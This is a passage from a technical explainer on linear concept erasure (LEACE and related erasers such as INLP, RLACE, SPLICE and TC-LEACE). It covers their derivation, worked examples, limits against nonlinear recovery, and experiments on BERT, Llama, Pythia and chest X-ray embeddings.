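the class means must then be equal. A representation that no logistic regression can exploit is thus safe from linear predictors under every other convex loss too. The fourth condition follows from the second because a linear predictor's average score depends only on the average of X. In the other direction, applying the fourth condition to predictors that simply return one coordinate of X gives equal means.

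For a concept with two values, let δ be the difference between the class means. EleutherAI, the group behind LEACE, proved in a later note that a linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor only if its weights have a positive inner product with δ, provided the loss is convex and falls as the score moves towards the right answer. Conversely, any weights with a positive inner product with δ can beat the constant after suitable rescaling and shifting. If the class means differ, a linear predictor can therefore use any direction except those perpendicular to δ to predict the concept better than a constant does.

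### Four clusters with equal means

Suppose X takes four equally likely values, (1,1), (−1,−1), (1,−1) and (−1,1), and Z is the sign of the product x₁x₂. Z is then positive for the first two points and negative for the last two. Both classes have mean (0,0), so the data already satisfy linear guardedness, and LEACE would leave them unchanged. But the product x₁x₂ determines Z, so the mutual information between X and Z is the full 1 bit.

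The classes have the same means but different covariances, because x₁ and x₂ always agree in one class and always disagree in the other. Avitan and colleagues identify such differences as the signal left for nonlinear probes after LEACE. A later section reports how much these probes recover.

A linear rule can also beat a constant guess here, even though the concept is linearly guarded. Predicting "positive" whenever x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1 gets (1,1), (1,−1) and (−1,1) right and only (−1,−1) wrong, for an accuracy of 75 per cent, compared with 50 for a constant guess. The theorem still holds, because it concerns convex losses, not accuracy. If a logistic model uses x₁ + x₂ − 1 as the score for "positive", the loss is 0.313 nats on each of the three correct points and 3.049 on the wrong one. The average is 0.997, which is worse than the constant's 0.693, and no rescaling of the score can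 bring it below 0.693.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) defined guardedness by accuracy, requiring that no classifier in the family do better than guessing the majority class. By that definition, the four clusters are not linearly guarded. Equal class means guarantee guardedness only under the convex-loss definition. The two definitions can also disagree the other way round, because if nine in ten examples share one label, a linear classifier may be unable to beat the majority guess even though the class means differ. Accuracy is also harder to work with, since it jumps as a threshold crosses a data point and has no useful derivative.

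Rankings can also reveal a difference between the classes. A common measure of a score is its AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the class means are equal. Suppose negatives always score 0, while positives score 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both means are 0, but the AUROC is 0.75. A logistic regression fitted to these scores would predict the same probability for every example, so detecting the difference requires another method.

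### Deriving the eraser

An affine eraser has the form r(x) = Px + b. Its covariance with the concept is

Cov(r(X), Z_k) = P · Cov(X, Z_k)

so r(X) satisfies linear guardedness exactly when P sends each of these covariance vectors to zero. The constant b has no effect on this. For a two-valued concept, all the covariance vectors lie along δ, because the covariance of X with a 0/1 label equals the label's variance times the difference in means, as EleutherAI shows in another note. A projection that removes just one dimension therefore has no choice about which one. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, state this consequence for their own two-valued concept, whether a sentence is true or false.

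Many matrices satisfy the condition, including P = 0, which erases everything. LEACE uses the one that minimises the mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖². The minimum is hard to see directly because the coordinates of X are usually correlated, so the derivation first changes to uncorrelated coordinates.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of X, and assume for now that it is invertible. The whitened vector U = Σ^(−1/2)(X − μ) has uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1. Whitening turns each covariance vector into Σ^(−1/2)Cov(X, Z_k). We then rotate the axes of U so that the first m of them span these whitened vectors. After the rotation, only the first m coordinates of U are correlated with the concept.

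Each coordinate of X − μ and of its edited version is a weighted sum of the coordinates of U. Because the coordinates of U are uncorrelated with variance 1, the mean squared difference between two such sums is the sum of the squared differences between their weights. Guardedness requires the edited version to have zero weight on the first m coordinates of U. It doesn't constrain the other weights, so keeping them unchanged minimizes the mean squared difference.

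In the original coordinates, this solution is

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the whitened covariance vectors. Reading the last term from right to left, the eraser subtracts the mean, whitens, picks out the part that covaries with the concept and undoes the whitening. It then subtracts the result from x. If some directions of X have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse. Since the argument treats each coordinate of X separately, the same eraser remains optimal if some coordinates matter more than others. The proof covers every squared distance that comes from an inner product.

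For a two-valued concept, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

LEACE thus moves every input along the mean difference δ, by an amount that depends on the score δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). Linear discriminant analysis uses the same score, up to scale, to separate the two classes. After the edit, every input has the same score.

Calculating the LEACE eraser requires only means and covariances, which a program can accumulate in one pass over the data. LEACE can also erase a numerical concept such as age, but the guarantee then covers only squared error.

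### A two-dimensional example

Take two equally common classes with means (1,0) and (−1,0), and let the covariance matrix of all the data together be

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, but it is correlated with the first. The difference in means is δ = (2,0), and the inverse covariance is

Σ⁻¹ = ⅓ · [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]

This gives δᵀΣ⁻¹x = (4x₁ − 2x₂)/3 and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 8/3. Their ratio is (2x₁ − x₂)/4. Multiplying by δ gives (x₁ − x₂/2, 0), and subtracting that from x gives

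r(x₁, x₂) = (x₂/2, x₂)

The mean squared change is E[(x₁ − x₂/2)²] = 2 − 1 + ½ = 1.5. Both output coordinates are multiples of x₂, whose mean is zero in each class, so the class means are now equal.

The obvious alternative is the orthogonal projection, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), with a mean squared change of E[x₁²] = 2. It also equalises the class means, but it discards the part of x₁ that x₂ predicts, even though that part carries no linear information about Z. LEACE keeps that part, and its factor of one half is the slope of a regression of x₁ on x₂.

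Both edits move points horizontally, but onto different lines. The orthogonal projection moves them onto the vertical axis, which is at a right angle to the direction of movement. LEACE moves them onto the line x₁ = x₂/2, which is not at a right angle to that direction, so the projection is called oblique. Guardedness fixes only the directions that P sends to zero. We can choose the subspace on which the points land, and choosing it to suit the data's correlations reduces the average change. Earlier researchers had assumed that the best eraser must be orthogonal, because an orthogonal projection takes each point to the nearest point of a subspace that is already given.

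The slant arises because the projection is done in the whitened space. Whitening turns the horizontal direction (1,0) into (0.789, −0.211), which points 15 degrees below the horizontal. The orthogonal projection then maps every point onto the line perpendicular to that direction, through (0.211, 0.789). Undoing the whitening sends this line to the one through (0.577, 1.155), which is x₁ = x₂/2.

### When the smaller edit matters

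The saving of 0.5 can make no difference to a linear model that is refitted after erasure. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear model refitted on either output makes the same predictions. The proof assumes that the loss has a unique minimum and that the model is fitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). In the example, either eraser leaves a new linear classifier only x₂, which the classifier can rescale as needed.

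The choice of projection matters when the weights stay fixed, as they do in a language model's later layers. Suppose a linear function with fixed weights computes x₁ + x₂. LEACE changes its output to 1.5x₂, which has a mean squared difference of 1.5 from the original. The orthogonal projection changes the output to x₂, and the mean squared difference is 2. The choice also matters when a classifier is trained with regularisation, which penalises the large weights needed to undo a rescaling.

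Holstege and colleagues use this freedom in their eraser, SPLICE, to preserve the covariance of X with a task label Y while removing the covariance with Z. Suppose that X covaries with Y along (1,1) in the example. The matrix must then send (1,0) to zero and leave (1,1) unchanged, so r(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₂). The mean squared change to X is 2, the same as for the orthogonal projection, but the output of a fixed linear predictor of Y keeps all of its covariance with Y. SPLICE cannot preserve the covariance with Y if that covariance lies along the direction that must be removed.

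LEACE is optimal only among affine functions of X. An eraser that also uses the true label can change X less by moving each class mean to the overall mean. In the example, it subtracts 1 from x₁ in one class and adds 1 in the other, for a mean squared change of exactly 1. But the size of the shift can reveal the label. If X is always a whole number and the means of two equally common classes differ by 0.5, the eraser adds 0.25 in one class and subtracts 0.25 in the other, so the fractional part reveals the class. EleutherAI reports preliminary experiments in which neural networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. LEACE cannot increase the mutual information with Z because it never uses the label of the input it edits.

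A third eraser falls between these two. It can be any function of X, linear or not, but does not use the label. EleutherAI derives its formula, which replaces the linear score with f(x) = E[Z | X = x], the true probability of the concept given the representation. In the example, this eraser would change X by somewhere between 1 and 1.5, depending on the shape of the two classes. However, f is difficult to estimate when X has thousands of dimensions.

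LEACE minimises the average change, but it can make individual vectors longer, as when it moves (0,2) to (1,2) in the example. When the researchers applied LEACE at every layer, the vectors in some models grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing LEACE's matrix with that of an orthogonal projection. Any such mixture still sends the covariance vectors to zero, so the guarantee still holds.

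### INLP and RLACE

The 2016 work on word embeddings found its gender directions from hand-picked pairs such as "he" and "she". *Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions instead. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects X onto the nullspace of the classifier's weights, and repeats both steps on the result. On 15,000 gendered words and 7,500 neutral ones, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100 to 49.3 per cent.

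INLP needs so many rounds because a classifier uses correlations between coordinates, so its weights usually do not point along δ. In the two-dimensional example, a least-squares classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, which points along (2,−1). Projecting that direction out leaves a single coordinate, (x₁ + 2x₂)/√5, whose class means are still 0.447 and −0.447. A second round removes that coordinate too, so the two rounds together remove all of the data's variance, which is 4.

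*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* used the same fact about least-squares regression to prove that INLP can remove more dimensions than necessary. Its alternative, RLACE, treats erasure as a game in which one player chooses an orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions and the other chooses the linear predictor that does best on the result. For squared error, the exact solution is to remove the direction of the covariance between X and the label. *LEACE* later showed that removing this direction is enough for every convex loss. For logistic regression, RLACE has no exact solution and alternates gradient steps between the two players. Because orthogonal projections do not form a convex set, RLACE searches a convex set that contains them.

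*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found the right direction with a simpler method, which projects out the difference in means once. In the paper's tests on word embeddings, this guarded against linear classifiers as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it disturbed the nearest neighbours of random words less. INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations. The approach lacked a proof that a single projection suffices and an account of which projection does the least damage.

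| Eraser | Result for (x₁, x₂) | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by class, using the true label | (x₁ − 1, x₂) or (x₁ + 1, x₂) | 1 |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 |
| Orthogonal projection, including RLACE with squared error | (0, x₂) | 2 |
| SPLICE, if the task covariance lies along (1,1) | (x₂, x₂) | 2 |
| INLP with least-squares classifiers | (0, 0) | 4 |

The difference is larger when the concept has more values. *LEACE* compares the methods on removing part of speech, with 18 tags such as noun and verb, from the representations of the language model BERT. Every word has exactly one tag, so the 18 covariance vectors add up to zero and LEACE has to remove at most 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

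Researchers erase part of speech from BERT's representations one layer at a time to find out where the model depends on it. The answer seemed to change when LEACE replaced INLP as the eraser. INLP damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6, whereas LEACE did only slight damage until layer 8 and the most at layer 11. INLP removes hundreds of dimensions, so much of the damage it causes may have nothing to do with part of speech.

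### Gender in BERT's biographies

The paper's main fairness test uses short biographies labeled by gender (Z) and profession (Y). X is BERT's last-layer vector for a special token that represents the whole text. After LEACE removed a single dimension, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. RLACE came close, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster.

The researchers then tested whether a profession classifier is equally accurate for men and women. For each profession, they took the share of women in it whom the classifier identifies correctly and subtracted the corresponding share for men. The overall gap is the root mean square of these differences across professions.

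| Representation and classifier | Profession accuracy | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The paper's description of the middle row is ambiguous. It mentions fitting the classifier on the erased vectors but reports refitting as a separate step, so the middle row presumably uses the weights learned on the original vectors. If so, erasure lowered accuracy by two points and reduced the gap by 58 per cent. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

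Refitting reversed about two-thirds of the improvement in the gap. This is consistent with the theorem, because erasure equalises the average vectors of women and men across the whole dataset, while the gap compares women and men within one profession, where the averages may still differ. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noted in *Null It Out* that a dataset can be guarded for gender as a whole while gender remains predictable among the nurses alone. When training INLP for fair classification, they therefore fitted each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession.

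A different linear eraser would not have helped much here. Holstege and colleagues showed that, without regularisation, any projection that removes only the mean difference leads to the same refitted classifier, so the gap would also be the same. An operator who expects others to train new classifiers on the erased vectors should judge the method by the figure for the refitted classifier.

### The fitting sample and new data

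The theorem concerns averages under one distribution. On the sample used to fit the eraser, LEACE makes the class means equal up to rounding error. But the operator wants protection on new inputs, whose true means and covariances are unknown, so LEACE removes an estimate of the mean difference rather than the true one.

The eraser maps the estimated difference between the class means to zero, so the only part of the true difference that remains is the estimation error, after the same projection. In whitened coordinates, with two equally common classes and n examples, each coordinate of the estimated difference has an error variance of about 4/n, so the squared length of the remainder over d coordinates is about 4d/n. He et al. derive the same d/n scaling and find that, for a concept with a strong signal, the remainder does not depend on the signal's strength.

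With vectors of 768 numbers and 10,000 labelled examples, the class means of new data would still be about 0.55 standard deviations apart along the worst direction after erasure. With 100,000 examples, the distance falls to about 0.18. For the same protection, vectors of 4,096 numbers need more than five times as many examples as vectors of 768. A recipient still has to find the worst direction using its own labelled examples, which is easier if it has many of them.

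The choice of data also determines whether a test of the eraser is informative. On the sample used to fit the eraser, a logistic regression trained to its optimum returns a constant score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. He and colleagues point out that this happens by construction and therefore provides no evidence about new data. In their own experiments, they fit the eraser on one group of people, train the attackers on a second, and score every attacker on a third, with no overlap between the groups.

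## What classifiers and later layers can recover from a linearly erased representation

Some linear classifiers trained on r(X) for another purpose can still depend on gender, even after gender has been erased so well that no linear predictor of it does better than a constant guess on new data. The later layers of a network are even less certain to ignore it. Earlier work relied on the inference that linear classifiers would ignore a linearly erased concept, including *Null It Out* and *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which removes properties from a language model's vectors to see how its predictions change.

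### Two labels or four

If r(X) is statistically independent of Z, so is any function of r(X), including a classifier's label, because no function of r(X) has more mutual information with Z than r(X) itself. This rule, the data-processing inequality, does not hold for V-information, which processing can increase.

A linear function of a linear function is still linear, so a linear predictor can recover a linearly erased concept only if a nonlinear step comes before it. A linear classifier's scores are therefore as well guarded as the erased representation. But a classifier normally returns the label with the highest score, and choosing that label is a nonlinear step, so the guarantee may not hold for the labels.

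In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that two-label linear classifiers are safe if the predictors used to recover the concept Z are "discretised". Such a predictor gives a concept value the probability δ on one side of a linear boundary and 1 − δ on the other, with δ fixed in advance. If these predictors can extract less than ε of information about Z from r(X), they can also extract less than ε from the label of any two-label linear classifier. A predictor that sees only the label can repeat it, reverse it or ignore it. Each of these guesses depends only on which side of one linear boundary r(X) falls, so a discretised predictor could already make it from r(X) directly.

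Equal class means are not enough to satisfy this assumption. A discretised predictor always has the same confidence, so its expected loss depends only on how often it is right. The theorem therefore requires that no linear rule beat a constant guess in accuracy. In the previous section's four clusters, where Z is the sign of x₁x₂, the class means are equal and the data satisfy LEACE's guarantee exactly, but the rule x₁ + x₂ > 1 predicts Z with 75 per cent accuracy. The rule returns "yes" only for the point (1,1), where Z is positive, and "no" for the other three points, where Z is positive one time in three. Its output therefore has 0.31 bits of mutual information with Z, out of a possible 1 bit.

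Ravfogel and colleagues also give a bound in terms of accuracy, for a concept Z with two equally common values. If no linear rule predicts Z more than ε better than chance, then the share of inputs that get a particular label differs by at most 2ε between the two values of Z. This follows because the label can serve as a guess at Z, with an accuracy of one half plus half the difference in shares. In the four clusters, ε is 0.25, and half of the positive inputs and none of the negative ones get a "yes", a difference of exactly 2ε. The bound holds even if some professions are mostly men, as long as the whole dataset is balanced.

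Linear erasure no longer protects Z when the classifier has four labels, one per quadrant. With weights α(1,1), α(−1,1), α(−1,−1) and α(1,−1), the input (1,1) gets scores of 2α, 0, −2α and 0. At α = 3, the softmax gives the first label a probability of 0.995. The label identifies the quadrant, which determines Z, so a second linear classifier that receives the label as four 0/1 inputs can recover the full bit. The scores themselves don't help a linear predictor of Z, because each one averages zero for both values of Z.

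The paper generalises this example to any two-valued concept for which linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one concept value. Some multiclass linear classifier then produces labels that reveal almost the full bit of information about the concept, however well the vector is guarded. A language model's final layer is a multiclass linear classifier whose labels are the tokens of its vocabulary.

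In the experiments, X was BERT's vector for a short biography, Z was the person's gender, and the eraser was RLACE. After erasure, linear classifiers predicted gender at most 2 percentage points better than the majority guess. The researchers trained two-label classifiers for 15 pairs of professions, and the labels revealed far less about gender than the original vectors did. They also trained classifiers solely to produce labels that reveal gender. With two labels, these classifiers leaked a little, and with four to eight they revealed gender almost completely. Only these adversarial classifiers were tested with more than two labels, so the results show that such a leak is possible but not how much an ordinary profession classifier would leak.

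### Inputs that share a task label

An ordinary classifier can also reveal the concept because its task is associated with that concept. If most surgeons in a dataset are men, the label "surgeon" is evidence of gender, however the classifier arrived at it. He and colleagues call this imputation and distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is what r(X) reveals about Z among inputs with the same task label. They consider hospitals that share embeddings of medical images so that others can predict a diagnosis. Imputation is unavoidable if the recipients learn the diagnosis, but conditional leakage gives them information about the patient beyond what the diagnosis reveals.

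An eraser cannot in general prevent both. Let P(Y=1 | Z=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | Z=0) = 0.2, and suppose that r(X) is linearly guarded within each task group. Its mean then depends only on Y. If the two means are m₁ and m₀,

E[r(X) | Z=1] = 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀

E[r(X) | Z=0] = 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀

The difference is 0.6(m₁ − m₀). Linear guardedness over the whole population requires this difference to be zero, so m₁ must equal m₀. The two task groups then have equal means, and by the theorem behind LEACE, no linear predictor of Y can do better than a constant guess.

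In general, the difference is β(m₁ − m₀), where β = P(Y=1 | Z=1) − P(Y=1 | Z=0), so any association between task and concept creates the conflict. The proof does not depend on how r works, so every eraser that achieves guardedness over the whole population must either lose the linear task signal or leave conditional leakage.

LEACE usually leaves some of the task signal. Suppose a linear task score is on average 1 higher for Y=1 than for Y=0, whatever the value of Z. Equal overall means then force the scores for Z=1 down by 0.6:

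| | Mean score, Y=0 | Mean score, Y=1 | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z=0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Z=1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Someone who knows Y can now use the score to predict Z. Task performance also falls, because a typical positive (Y=1, Z=1) scores only 0.4 more than a typical negative (Y=0, Z=0). If both values of Z are equally common, such pairs make up 64 per cent of all positive-negative pairs. Pairs that go against the association are now further apart, at 1.6, but they make up only 4 per cent.

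The effect on accuracy depends on how much the scores vary. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the means of the two task groups are two standard deviations apart within each concept group, a typical positive outscores a typical negative 92 per cent of the time without the shift and 71 per cent with it.

Conditional leakage can remain after erasure even when the task label Y and the concept Z are independent. Suppose Z=1 shifts the vector in one direction when Y=1 and in the opposite direction when Y=0. If the groups are the same size, the two shifts cancel in the overall means, so LEACE removes nothing.

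### Erasing within each task group

He and colleagues propose erasing the concept within each task group instead of overall. Their eraser, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), uses the covariances of X with Z within the two task groups, c₀ and c₁, in place of the overall covariance. The projection Q in the LEACE formula is then onto the span of the whitened c₀ and c₁, and the rest of the formula is unchanged. For a two-valued task and concept, TC-LEACE removes at most two dimensions. It must be fitted on examples labeled for both task and concept, but can be applied to new inputs without labels. On the fitting data, r(X) is linearly guarded within each task group. The overall means of r(X) for the two concept values still differ, but only by the amount that the association between Y and Z implies.

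The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Y is pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around a lung), and Z is the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment that reveals part of the patient's medical history. Y and Z are strongly associated, with β about 0.77. The embeddings come from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

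| Predicting | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, an attacker can still predict the erased concept with a score of 0.771 among images with the same diagnosis, even though the embeddings would pass two common privacy checks. In the first check, a linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the fitting sample, as LEACE guarantees. In the second, the best attack on the embedding alone scores 0.804, less than the 0.886 that an attacker could reach from the diagnosis without any embedding. By the second check, TC-LEACE would also appear to leak more than LEACE, although the two hardly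 differ once the attacker knows the diagnosis.

The linear classifier loses about three-quarters less performance with TC-LEACE than with LEACE. LEACE makes treated cases harder to detect than untreated ones, as expected from the table of scores, whereas treated cases were easier to detect in the original embeddings. The neural network loses little performance with either eraser, so linear erasure mainly hurts recipients who use linear models.

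Neither eraser offers much protection against nonlinear attackers, which the next section covers. The linear attacker's scores of 0.606 and 0.624 reflect both the theoretical conflict and estimation error, since the eraser was fitted to other images. To separate the two, the researchers fitted the erasers directly to the released embeddings. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but only 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. Evidence is limited for the rarer combination, a tube without pneumothorax, because each test set had only about 34 such images.

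They also tested a method that uses the true label to subtract the average difference between images with and without a tube. Within diagnosis groups, a neural network detected the tube better after this subtraction than in the original embeddings, by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the image model. An eraser that uses the label can add information about the label to its output, as the previous section explained.

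The pattern is weaker where task and concept are less closely associated. The researchers tested four image models on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. For one model, CLIP, a linear attacker given the task label scored 0.579 on average after LEACE, and 0.619 in the third of attribute pairs with the strongest association. In that third, TC-LEACE prevented about two-thirds of the linear classifiers' losses on pairs of images that differ in the concept. In the third with the weakest association, it did slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it can remove an extra dimension. Over all 85 attribute pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

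### Preserving the task signal

SPLICE (SPLINCE in later work), the eraser from the previous section that preserves the covariance of X with Y, also faces this conflict. It guarantees both overall guardedness and a linear task signal, so it necessarily leaves conditional leakage whenever Y and Z are associated. In the chest X-ray experiment, retrained linear models performed almost the same after SPLICE as after LEACE, with differences of at most 0.009.

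SPLICE is more useful when the classifier's weights stay fixed. Holstege and colleagues tested it on the last layer of three Llama language models with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". They aimed to remove the influence of stereotypes about professions on the choice between "he" and "she" but preserve the influence of each profession's meaning. Each profession has one score for how strongly stereotypes associate it with men and another for how strongly its meaning does. The meaning score is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" change when a score rises by one unit, so a factor of 1 means no influence.

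| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLICE | Meaning: original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both erasers almost eliminate the influence of stereotypes, and SPLICE keeps more of the influence of meaning. On this measure, the influence of meaning fell by 29 per cent in Llama 3, although the paper describes it as "increased or preserved". In the Llama 2 models it rose by more than half, which is also a side effect. Preserving a covariance is evidently not the same as preserving the model's behaviour. SPLICE also sometimes fails in middle layers, and Holstege and colleagues point out that it can distort X because it prioritises the task covariance over keeping the change small.

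Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, try to separate the task from the concept before erasing the concept. They measure how much harder the task becomes to predict when LEACE removes the concept, train a transformation of X to reduce this interference, and then apply an existing eraser to the result. On average, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of task label and concept value by 21.89 percentage points, with similar leakage. The proof by He and colleagues also applies to the resulting vectors, so conditional leakage remains if the overall means are equal and the vectors keep a linear task signal.

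### How later layers rebuild a concept

The four clusters also show how a network's nonlinear later layers can recover a linearly erased concept. Two ordinary feed-forward units can compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂). Their sum is 2 at both positive points and 0 at both negative ones, so a linear probe can predict Z without error one layer after a perfect linear erasure. Later layers can also recover the concept by attending to positions that the eraser did not edit.

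*Amnesic Probing* tested whether later layers of BERT could recover a linearly erased concept. It used INLP to remove part of speech, with 12 broad tags, from one layer at a time and then trained probes on the layers after it. When the input contained the word itself, erasure in any of the first seven layers reduced the later probes' accuracy by only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points. Erasure in the second half of the network reduced it by 16.6 to 46.4 points. When a mask token hid the word and erasure was at the second layer, later probes reached only 32.7 to 42.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 31.8 per cent for always guessing the most common tag. The visible word probably explains much of the difference, because BERT can work out its part of speech from other traces of its identity.

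*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent from a transformer's vectors. After the next attention block, a linear probe explained 90.9 per cent of the variance in this measure, compared with 91.2 per cent in the unedited model. The experiment does not establish whether the model recomputed the same internal quantity or formed a different one that also predicts the measure.

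Recovery complicates experiments that use erasure to find out what a model relies on. If erasing a concept at an early layer hardly changes the output, the model may not use the concept, or later layers may have recovered it. The previous section reported that using LEACE to erase part of speech before layer 8 did little harm to BERT's word predictions. This result does not rule out that BERT uses part of speech in its early layers.

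### Separating the concept from collateral damage

The opposite error is to attribute damage from other causes to the loss of the concept, as can happen with INLP. *Amnesic Probing* therefore compares each erasure with the removal of the same number of random directions. Its main experiment erases the concept from BERT's last layer. Only the final map is applied after that, so no later layer can rebuild the concept.

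*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated this experiment with different erasers. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words that are visible in the input. Without any edit, this accuracy is 94.12 per cent. The "random" columns give the accuracy after removing as many random directions as the eraser beside them removes.

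| Property removed | INLP | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, 41 classes | 8.74 | 4.67 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Fine part of speech, 45 classes | 14.60 | 4.86 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Broad part of speech, 12 classes | 72.95 | 90.21 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

INLP made 765 projections to remove fine part of speech from vectors of 768 numbers. For this property and for grammatical relations, random removal did more damage than INLP, so we can't tell from the drop with INLP whether BERT uses them. LEACE's effects were much smaller, but always larger than its control's. The 23-point gap for fine part of speech is good evidence that the final map depends on it. In a further check, giving the model the correct tags and retraining it brought accuracy after LEACE back to between 96.6 and 96.8 per cent.

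Erasing part of speech mainly hurts the prediction of grammatical words. When *Amnesic Probing* removed broad part of speech from the representations of masked words, BERT's accuracy fell from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent on conjunctions, but only from 42.9 to 34.3 per cent on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Part of speech is probably more useful for predicting conjunctions because there are only a few of them, whereas there are thousands of nouns.

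### Concept scrubbing

To prevent later layers from using a concept that they have rebuilt, *LEACE* applies an eraser at every layer. Fitting all the erasers to the unedited model and then switching them on together may fail, because an edit at one layer changes the vectors that reach the next. Concept scrubbing therefore works through the network in order:

1. Convert the labelled text into the vectors that enter the first layer.
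2. Fit a LEACE eraser to the vectors that enter the current layer, and save it.
3. Apply the eraser to these vectors.
4. Run the layer on the erased vectors to get the input to the next layer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last layer.

INLP is unsuitable for scrubbing because it removes so many dimensions that a model edited at several layers produces gibberish. LEACE makes scrubbing feasible, but the vectors of all examples must pass through the network together, one layer at a time. Storing them took up to 500 gigabytes in the paper's experiments. Recomputing them saves the space, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

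The guarantee covers linear predictors at the input to each layer. Nonlinear operations inside a layer can still use information the eraser left behind. The procedure does not edit the last layer's output, so the final map may receive part-of-speech information that this layer has rebuilt.

The researchers scrubbed part of speech from seven language models. An automatic tagger labeled about 4.2 million tokens, and the researchers measured the models' performance on another 4.2 million. The table gives the average number of bits a model uses to encode one byte of text, so lower is better. SAL (spectral attribute removal) removes the same directions as LEACE but does not adjust for correlations between coordinates. The last column is a baseline that predicts each token from its frequency alone.

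| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

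After part-of-speech information was scrubbed from LLaMA 7B, the model needed two and a half times as many bits to encode text, while removing random directions at every layer had no measurable effect. The paper takes this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech.

The Pythia results need more cautious interpretation. After scrubbing, the 6.9-billion-parameter model needs 3.57 bits per byte, while the frequency baseline needs 2.66 without using any context, including the parts of speech of the preceding words. If scrubbing had removed only part-of-speech information, the model should have been able to match or beat the baseline, provided its later layers could adapt to the loss. But their weights are fixed, and they receive vectors unlike any in training. Much of the increase in bits per byte after scrubbing probably reflects this mismatch rather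 than the value of part of speech for predicting text. The same must be true to some extent of the 160-million and 12-billion models, which also did worse than the baseline.

SAL provides further evidence of collateral damage. It gives the same linear guarantee as LEACE, yet LLaMA 7B's loss is 1.51 bits per byte higher after SAL than after LEACE. Losing linear information about part of speech cannot explain this difference, because both erasers remove all of it. The paper concludes that using SAL would have led to overestimating the concept's importance. Using LEACE may also lead to an overestimate, though a smaller one, because it minimises the average change to the vectors at each layer, not the damage to the model's predictions.

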